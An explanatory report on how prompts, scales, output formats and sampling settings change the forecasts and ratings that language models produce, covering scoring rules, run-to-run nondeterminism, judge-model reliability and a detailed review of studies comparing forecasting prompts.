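# Using language models to produce forecasts and ratings: how prompts, scales and formats change the answer

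## What structured forecasts and ratings are, and how they are scored

A structured forecast is a probability for a precisely defined event, given in a fixed format that a program can read. A structured rating is a score for a text or other item on a scale the requester has defined. People have long collected both from experts and survey panels. They now also collect them from large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use the answers in other work.

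Forecasting tournaments are the most visible users of model forecasts. *FutureEval*, a benchmark from the forecasting platform Metaculus, runs major models with one fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions and scores them as the questions resolve. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports probabilities from three AI forecasting systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Social scientists use models to rate texts on qualities such as the tone of a speech. Developers use one model, called a judge model, to grade another's answers. AI risk analysts ask models for the probabilities of events that have never happened.

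Language models' forecasts have become good enough to take seriously. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models without access to news, and most did about as well as answering 50% to every question, or worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though its human forecasts date from 2024.

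The number a model returns depends on what the model has learned and on elicitation, meaning everything the requester does to get an answer: wording, scale, conversation, output format and sampling settings.

### From a prompt to a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. During pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and they then train it further to be an assistant. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats both steps until the answer is complete.

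Temperature controls how strongly the software favors high-scoring tokens when it picks the next one. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the chance of picking that token at temperature *T* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the next token is "7" with probability 0.6 and "6" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1. The split is 0.69 to 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and 0.55 to 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Anthropic warns that identical requests can still produce different answers at that setting, although Third Bit's *How LLMs Work* describes the output as deterministic.

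A model that writes "70%" has produced a verbalised probability, which is text that the software picked token by token like any other text. The token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of an answer, such as the word "Yes". The two can differ, and many requesters see only the verbalised probability.

Requests to commercial models consist of messages with different roles. A system message contains standing instructions, a user message contains the particular question, and an assistant message contains the model's reply. OpenAI now calls the message with the application's instructions a "developer message" and gives those instructions priority over the user's.

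Many current models also generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The requester pays for these tokens but can read only an optional summary of them. An effort setting influences how much the model reasons. An answer of "0.7" may therefore follow many pages of reasoning or almost none.

Some of these controls are disappearing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature from their requests. Reasoning is always on, and effort defaults to high. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a request that doesn't set effort runs one level higher after a switch to Fable 5.2, with no error message.

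### Two requests and the records they produce

Halawi and colleagues give a sample question about SpaceX's Starship rocket. As a request to a model, it might look like this:

```
Question: Will Starship lift off before 1 May 2023?
Background: SpaceX got its launch licence on 14 April.
A frozen valve stopped an attempt on 17 April.
Resolution: Yes if the rocket leaves the pad intact, under its
own power, by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April.
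Today's date: 18 April 2023.
Give the probability of Yes from 0 to 1. Return JSON with the
fields "question_id", "probability" and "reason".
```

An illustrative reply:

```
{"question_id": "starship-01",
 "probability": 0.7,
 "reason": "Licence in hand; the valve fault looks minor."}
```

JSON is a plain-text format for data. Braces enclose a record, and each field has a name in quotation marks, a colon and a value. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have, with their types and permitted values. Some services enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

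A rating request has the same parts, with a scale in place of the probability:

```
Evidence: In one river basin, the new method reduced the
forecast error in 7 of 10 floods.
Claim: The new method may improve flood forecasts in this basin.
Rate how well the evidence supports the claim, from 1 (the claim
goes far beyond the evidence) to 5 (the claim stays within it).
Return JSON with the fields "item_id", "score" and "reason".
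```

```
{"item_id": "claim-17",
 "score": 5,
 "reason": "The claim is hedged and limited to one basin."}
```

The two descriptions in parentheses are a very short rubric, the written criteria that a rater has to follow.

Whoever writes requests like these makes a good many choices, some of them by leaving a setting alone:

- the model, and the dated version of it (OpenAI recommends fixing the version, because versions within one family can give different results)
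- the system message, if there is one
- the background: the Starship request mentions the frozen valve but says nothing about how often launches slip
- the direction of the question, lift-off or no lift-off
- the scale, which could have been percentages, odds or words, and how many of its levels have a description
- the order of the fields: both records put the number first, so the written reason came too late to affect it
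- one item per conversation, or many in a row
- temperature and effort, including the defaults
- how many times to send the request, and how to combine the answers

These choices do not all matter equally. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities such as the average funding of a certain class of company, giving either the parameters of a probability distribution or five percentiles. The request for parameters needed a long warning about units, because a model that writes 30 instead of the logarithm of 30 puts the median at about 10 trillion dollars. In tests on two models, the choice of format, the system prompt, and the temperature or effort setting had no consequential effect on average performance, though individual answers can change a good deal even when the average does not.

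### Scoring a forecast

Starship lifted off on 20 April 2023, so the question resolved Yes. The Brier score of one forecast is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The same forecast would have scored 0.49 if the rocket had not lifted off. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

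The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a true probability *p*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. When *p* is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as an uninformative forecast of 0.5.

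A forecaster can get a low score without any skill. If only one event in ten on a list happens, a forecaster who answers 0.1 to everything scores 0.09 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast that ignores the content of every question. Scores from different question sets are also hard to compare. The human crowd scored 0.149 on the test questions of Halawi and colleagues, while the human baseline in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) was 0.061. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.146 on the second set, close to the crowd's score on the first but far worse than the human baseline on the same questions.

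Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% probability happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far forecasts are from this standard. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For example, if six of ten events forecast at 0.8 happen and three of ten events forecast at 0.3 happen, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

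AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's confidence in its answers separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For forecasts, the comparison is between events that happened and events that did not. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. In the example, 9 events happened and 11 did not, which makes 99 pairs. The forecasts rank 42 pairs correctly and 12 incorrectly, and 45 are ties, so the AUROC is 64.5/99, or 0.65.

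The three measures come apart when the numbers change:

| Forecasts for the same 20 events | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for ten, 0.3 for ten | 0.245 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 for ten, 0.3 for ten | 0.225 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 for all twenty | 0.248 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row gives every event the overall frequency, 9 in 20. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is the worst of the three. This illustrates the warning in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) that a lower ECE does not always mean a lower Brier score. In the second row, every 0.8 becomes 0.6. This improves the Brier score, but the forecasts sort the events exactly as before. A new prompt can have the same effect, so a better Brier score alone does not show that the prompt drew out more knowledge.

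Some papers, including *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), split the Brier score into parts using Murphy's 1973 method. For the first row, the score is 0.2475 (uncertainty, which depends only on the events) plus 0.02 (reliability) minus 0.0225 (resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). "Reliability" here means miscalibration, so a high value is bad. In the rest of this report, it means consistency, as it usually does in measurement.

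### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody could score the Starship forecast on the day it was due. Asking about events whose outcomes are already known avoids the wait, but it tests forecasting only if those events happened after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Every current model's training data include reports of the Starship launch, so asking about it now would test memory.

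*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's score improves when its training data covers the period it is asked to forecast. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21, so its earlier advantage did not come from better forecasting. The researchers also told nine models to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. This instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between questions from before and after the cutoffs. About 98% of the models' reasoning texts contained no visible reference to later events, so reading them was little help in spotting when a model had used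 later knowledge.

Forecasting tests should leave a margin after a model's published cutoff date, because the model's knowledge can extend a few months past it, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists two dates, one for the end of the training data and one up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026 for that model, but when the two dates differ, a forecasting test should use the end of the training data. Collecting forecasts on open questions and waiting for them to resolve avoids the problem, which is why ForecastBench takes 50 days to place a new system on its main leaderboard.

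### When a rating has no true value

Most ratings can't be checked against a later event. No event will show whether the flood claim deserved a 5 or a 4, so researchers usually compare the model's scores with those of human raters. These raters disagree among themselves, and scoring against their labels can reward the wrong thing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined RewardBench, a public test set in which a judge has to pick the better of two responses. A length control in that set had left the shorter response correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could do better than chance by always picking the shorter one.

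Without a true value, a requester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent, but consistent answers can be wrong. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability means getting the same answer on repetition. Its simplest measure is repeat-run agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when the requester sends an identical request again. Validity means that the answer measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless.

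They then tested seven judge models on scientific claims like the one about floods. When an edit changed only a claim's style, the judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time, as they should. When an edit changed the correct verdict, according to human annotators, the judges changed theirs only 31.9% of the time. All seven were better at detecting when a claim covered more cases ("in all basins") than when it was worded more strongly ("substantially and consistently improves"). A score of 5 for the hedged flood claim would mean little if the bold version also got a 5.

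This kind of error can also favour one side of a comparison. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to find false assertions in the work of a team of AI agents. It counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Such reports were more common in one of the study's two conditions, so the error biased the result. Three capable judge models reproduced the miscount when the researchers scored their labels in the original way.

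## Measuring random variation before comparing prompts

A judge model can give different verdicts on identical requests. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then sent the same requests again that day, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the verdicts on 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss. Someone who had reworded the instructions between the two runs could easily have attributed those switches to the new wording.

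### Why identical requests give different answers

At temperature 0 the software makes no random picks, so any variation must come from the token probabilities. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

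The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch, but a user doesn't control which batch a request lands in. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, and all the later text follows from that token.

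Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. That code took 42 seconds in a speed test that the standard software finished in 26. People who run their own models can accept the slower speed, but customers of a commercial service usually don't have the choice.

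Model outputs vary most from run to run on close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found substantial variation in token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none near 0 or 1. Yorke saw the same pattern in verdicts. On a rerun, the outcome changed for 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties, against about 5% of those with a clear preference. Judges that reasoned before answering changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes, and judges that returned only a label changed 2.0% to 7.0%. The label-only judges were not necessarily better, since a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly repeatable. The simplest of them called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5% with the default instructions.

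*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can replace a model without changing its name. Alternating two prompts within one session is therefore safer than running them a week apart.

### Repeating each prompt and subtracting

The remedy is to measure how much the answers change when the prompt stays the same, and to subtract that from the change between prompts. The requester sends every item twice with prompt A and twice with prompt B. Let *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ be the repeat-run agreement of the two prompts, and *C* the share of items on which an answer from A matches an answer from B. Then:

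excess disagreement = (*R*ᴀ + *R*ʙ)/2 − *C*

Suppose a judge rates 200 claims from 1 to 5, twice with each of two wordings. It gives the same score both times on 184 claims (92%) with wording A and on 176 (88%) with wording B, so repeat runs disagree on an average of 10% of claims. The two wordings agree on 164 claims (82%) and disagree on 18%. The excess disagreement from changing the wording is therefore 8 percentage points.

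Repeating only one of the prompts can hide an effect. For example, if wording A produces a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, while wording B always produces a 4, two runs of A agree half the time, and so do a run of A and a run of B. Subtracting the agreement between prompts from A's repeat-run agreement therefore gives zero. Averaging in B's perfect repeat-run agreement gives (0.5 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.25. In general, if the two prompts give answer *k* with probabilities *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ, the expected excess for an item is half the sum of (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)², which is zero only when each answer is equally likely under both prompts.

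Yorke's comparisons with the default instructions use the average of both repeats:

| Change to the judge's instructions | Change in overall score | Outcomes changed | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | about 1 point | 21.2% | n/a |
| Added a description of the task | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Asked for the label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

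Putting accuracy first barely moved the overall score because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, but it altered more individual verdicts than chance explains. Those changes hardly matter for deciding which of two models is better overall, though they matter a good deal if someone uses each verdict to flag a response for review. The label-only prompt's excess also depends on the baseline. It is 20.5 points against the default prompt's repeat runs alone and 36.0 against the label-only prompt's own, so a report should give the repeat-run agreement for both prompts.

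The same method works for long jobs done by agents. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent to determine the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions. The two copies with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions. Each of them disagreed with the third copy, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. The disagreement rate was about 2 percentage points higher between prompts, and roughly two thirds of that disagreement would have occurred even with the same prompt.

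The largest set of such measurements is in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which gave 25 judges 880 items under pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" When judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, excess disagreement averaged 18.1 points. It averaged 5.7 points for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Models from the same company tend to behave similarly, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the figures for coherence and fact-checking were clearly above 2 points, which they had set as the smallest effect of practical interest. Coherence also had five possible answers, while the other tasks had two, and merging its scores into "high" and "low" cut the excess to 7.4 points.

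A low excess is reassuring only if repeat-run agreement is high. One DeepSeek judge agreed with itself on 63.0% of the coherence ratings and agreed across wordings on 62.8%. Its answers were so noisy that a change of wording had little room to lower agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew no conclusions where repeat-run agreement was below 90%. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. Its repeat-run agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured wording effect shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the ratings had become less dependable.

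Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a judge gives nearly everything the same score. Kappa statistics correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five identical runs at temperature 0.7 had a kappa of only 0.39, while human annotators working from paraphrased instructions had 0.80. Exact agreement is too strict a test for probabilities, since 0.70 and 0.71 are nearly the same forecast. The requester can instead compare the average gap between runs of one prompt with the average gap between prompts.

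### What averaging removes

Averaging several answers to the same request reduces random variation, but not an error that all the answers share. If *k* answers are independent and each has variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/*k*. Suppose the right forecast is 0.60, and a model's answers have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected squared error of one answer is 0.02, with 0.01 from bias and 0.01 from random variation. Averaging four answers reduces the total to 0.0125, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.011, but no number of answers reduces it below the 0.01 from bias.

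*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows that the mean of several forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores. The improvement equals the variance of the forecasts. For example, if an event happens after forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, their scores of 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.10, while the mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool lowered the Brier score by less than 7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, but cut the squared inconsistency between the forecasts for a question and its negation by 76%. Most of that inconsistency was therefore random. The remaining Brier score reflects both error shared across runs and real uncertainty about the events, and repeating the request cannot separate the two.

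How runs are combined seems to matter less than having several. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the median of ten forecasts, or the mean without the highest and lowest, did about as well as the plain mean. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten was a poor substitute, scoring 0.1191 against 0.1199 with no aggregation (lower is better). A model that searched for facts to settle disagreements among the ten scored 0.1125, but it had new information.

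Using several different models helps less than it would if their answers were independent. The forecasts of seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.943. This leaves little variation for averaging to cancel, though it doesn't prove that the models made the same mistakes, since good forecasts of the same match should resemble each other. Direct evidence on judges' errors comes from a study by Kohli, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

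### How many questions a comparison needs

Averaging repeated answers doesn't reduce a second source of random variation, the selection of questions. Prompt A may beat prompt B on one set of questions and lose on another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "data noise" and separates it from the "prediction noise" of repeated answers. Running both prompts on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one removes much of the data noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for statistical significance if the analysis ignores the pairing. The threshold falls to 8 points with pairing, and to 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged repeats.

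For two forecasting prompts, let σ be the standard deviation of the per-question difference in Brier score, and δ the true average difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting δ with a test at the 5% level, a comparison needs about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

questions. With σ = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, that is (2.8 × 10)² = 784. Halving the difference to 0.005 raises the number to 3,136. A difference of 0.01 is a realistic target: the ten-run average above gained that much, and Bosse and colleagues improved a score from 0.141 to 0.132 by splitting questions into subquestions. Finer comparisons need far more. *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts the requirement at 2,200 to 15,500 predictions for detecting an edge of 0.003 to 0.008 over a prediction market.

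Running each prompt several times on every question can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the variance of 0.010 in the example consists of 0.006 from run-to-run variation and 0.004 from differences between questions. Averaging each prompt's score over five runs cuts the first part to 0.0012, and the required number of questions falls from 784 to 408. The total number of requests rises from 1,568 to 4,080, but this can be worthwhile because resolved questions are usually scarcer than requests.

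These figures assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. For example, 121 of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one event could settle several of them at once. A set of related questions like this provides less information than the same number of independent questions.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a prompt made no difference. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task that Bellibatlu and colleagues interpreted, the estimated wording effect was smaller than the smallest effect the data could reliably detect. They call such results uninformative, and a finding of "no effect" on fifty questions is uninformative for the same reason.

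### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Suppose someone tries 20 prompts that are all as good as the current one. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 questions and the same σ of 0.10, each measured difference has a standard error of 0.01, and the best-scoring of the 20 prompts will appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.019 on average. Comparing all the prompts with one set of control scores makes the tests less independent and these figures somewhat smaller, but the best prompt's lead is still due to chance. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) corrected for the number of prompts in its main analysis. Without that correction, its tests flagged six prompts as improvements.

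The simplest protection is to choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure its advantage on another. Alternatively, the requester can apply a stricter significance threshold, though dividing the 5% level by 20 raises the number of questions needed from 784 to about 1,500. Either way, authors should report how many prompts they tried. Random variation also affects rankings of models. Three identical runs of Yorke's default judge placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

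### Auditing many prompts at once

Pairwise subtraction becomes unwieldy with dozens of prompts. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, which estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions together. Here the texts take the place of the students, and versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the exam questions. The probability that prompt *p* gives text *j* a score of at least *k* is

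P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the text's underlying quality, which is the same for all prompts. Each prompt has its own α, which describes how sharply its scores respond to quality, and its own threshold β for each score. Take a text with θ = 0.5 and a prompt with α = 2. If the threshold for a 4 is at 0, the text has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more. If a typo in the prompt moves the threshold to 0.5, the chance drops to 50%.

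The researchers tested seven judge models with an original prompt and three lightly edited versions, which had typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. To calculate prompt consistency, *C*ᵥ, they measured how much the estimated quality varied among texts that received the same score under each of the four prompts, then divided the standard deviation of those four figures by their mean. They accepted values below 0.10. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and they accepted values above 0.7.

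A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When the judges rated images, ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, but *C*ᵥ ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so small edits to the prompt changed how they used the scale. A high ρ doesn't show that the ratings are valid, since those image ratings barely correlated with human ratings. When the judges rated whether dialogue was understandable, yes or no, ρ was only 0.34 to 0.53.

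Choi and colleagues also changed the scale for three other qualities of dialogue: naturalness, coherence and engagingness. Across the seven judges, ρ was 0.57 to 0.87 on the original 3-point scale, 0.90 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale and 0.81 to 0.97 on a 7-point scale. Going from three points to five raised ρ, but going to seven brought no consistent further gain. Part of the first improvement may come from the method itself, because a finer score gives the statistical model more information. Even on the 5-point scale, only 3 of the 21 combinations of judge and quality met the standard for *C*ᵥ, so the judges were still not robust to edits. More detailed instructions improved *C*ᵥ but hardly changed ρ. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and treated the outputs as deterministic, so *C*ᵥ also includes any remaining run-to-run variation.

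Prompt Specification Curve Analysis is a different kind of audit, covering choices well beyond typos. Crainic, Yee and Koh introduced it in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researcher lists every defensible way of setting up the request, runs the combinations, and calculates how much of the variance in the answers each choice explains. In the paper's test, models answered three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies as survey respondents. The test had 2,592 cells, covering six models and 600 specifications that differed in persona, question framing, system message style, temperature and number of worked examples.

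On gun control, question framing explained 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model, the next largest factor, explained 6.5%. On the study's other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. The direction of the difference between Democrats and Republicans was much more stable, matching expectations in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications on the three questions. But on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the models' partisan gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real respondents. Averaging over more prompts of the same kind would not correct that exaggeration.

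## Writing the prompt for a forecast

Much advice on prompting is about wording, such as asking the model to reason step by step, telling it that it is an expert, or reminding it to consider base rates (how often similar events have happened before). In forecasting, changes like these have mostly had small effects, and the clearest effects have been harmful. Larger gains have come from giving the model information it lacks, such as recent news or a base rate calculated from past data, and from changing how it combines that information.

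### The 38-prompt study

Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2025) tested 38 prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. In their first study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. All the questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training cutoffs. The control prompt contained only the question and a request for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 added or changed one element, and none supplied news or background.

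For every question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score. Their main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, and corrected for the number of prompts. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | What it asked for or added | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 45.3% | n/a |
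| Frequency-based reasoning | In how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | The historical frequency, then an adjustment for this case | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | −0.011 |
| Superforecaster persona | A statement that the model is a highly accurate forecaster | 45.3% | −0.001 |
| Tipping | A $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing at 50% | 45.8% | +0.006 |
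| Bayesian reasoning | A prior probability, revised after each piece of information | 47.6% | +0.030 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Five candidate answers, then a choice of the most promising | 47.0% | +0.033 |

After the correction, only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an increase of 0.03 removed most of their advantage over answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

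Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the steps of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind them. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told models to update on each new piece of information but gave them none, so they had to supply both the evidence and its weight from memory. The resulting forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Distance from 50% alone can't explain the worse scores, because chain-of-thought forecasts were 17.2 points away and scored slightly better than the control. Propose-evaluate-select loses the benefit of averaging its five answers because it chooses only one.

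The abstract's claim that references to base rates yield "slight benefits" rests on a second, simpler analysis. In the main analysis, neither of the gains in the table remained significant after the correction. In the simpler one, three prompts remained significantly better than the control: frequency-based reasoning (by 0.019), base rate first (0.016) and step-back, which asks for a general principle first (0.015). But the simpler analysis treats four models' answers to the same question as four independent results, which makes the gains look more certain than they are.

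The main analysis also seems to correct its p-values twice. The frequency prompt's z-score of −2.563 corresponds to a p-value of 0.010 before correction and 0.128 after it, but the published table lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one. The evidence for this prompt is therefore stronger than the table suggests, though after correction it still doesn't pass the usual 5% threshold. A real benefit of 0.01 also remains possible, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.015 or more, given its standard error of about 0.0055.

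Even a real gain might not mean that the prompt drew out more knowledge. Across the 37 prompts, those with a lower average forecast tended to have better Brier scores (a correlation of about 0.66). One would expect this if most questions resolved No, as forecasting questions usually do. Suppose that 30% resolved Yes. The frequency prompt's average forecast was 2.6 points lower than the control's, and lowering every control forecast by that amount would by itself improve the Brier score by about 0.007, half of the frequency prompt's gain. A forecaster could get that improvement without being any better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

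### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Real forecasting prompts usually combine several instructions, so the second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. It also added o1 and o1-mini, two models that reason before answering. Some prompts combined the more promising instructions from the first study, others came from earlier research, and three came from tools that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for writing or improving prompts.

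None of these prompts was significantly better than the control after correction. The best, which combined all the promising instructions from research on human forecasters, scored 0.009 better. Combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by only 0.004, less than either had alone. Combining the base-rate-first prompt with chain of thought gave no improvement. The researchers had picked the parts of these combinations because they did well on the same questions, which should have given the combinations an advantage. The prompts from the companies' tools scored between 0.004 better and 0.006 worse than the control. Results were similar for reasoning models and the other models.

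The only significant effect was again harmful. A prompt written by superforecasters raised the Brier score by 0.023. It told the model to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on final odds. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, while the six models' averages over all prompts were between about 41% and 45%. Instructions from expert forecasters can evidently make a model's forecasts worse, even if the experts find the same steps useful.

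### Results from older models

Wording mattered more for some earlier models. Halawi and colleagues tried five short prompts on 200 questions and averaged each prompt's Brier score across 14 models. The best prompt scored 0.246 and the worst 0.279, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. The best prompt required a number under all circumstances and told the model to give the base rate if it couldn't answer. Four longer prompts had similar Brier scores, so the researchers chose the one with the fewest refusals, which averaged 88 compared with 93 to 106 for the others.

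The longer prompts asked for arguments on both sides before the forecast. They improved the score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, from 0.353 with the short prompt to 0.264 (lower is better), but worsened that of the slightly larger Llama-2-13B from 0.226 to 0.268. The prompt style made almost no difference for GPT-4-1106-Preview, the strongest model in the test, which scored 0.208 with one style and 0.209 with the other.

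Halawi and colleagues then built a full forecasting system, choosing the best of 15 candidate sets of instructions. Without news, the system scored 0.206, only 0.002 better than GPT-4 with the short prompt. Adding news improved the score to 0.186, about ten times the gain from the search for better instructions. Adding a version of GPT-4 they had trained on successful forecasts improved it further, to 0.179.

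Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, gave Google's PaLM 2 several strategies that help human forecasters. They used 78 events from an internal prediction market at Google. A basic prompt scored 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. Every more elaborate approach did worse than the basic prompt:

- adding news headlines: 0.124
- arguing both sides: 0.155
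- starting from base rates: 0.156
- averaging the forecasts of several personas: 0.171
- breaking the event into steps: 0.190

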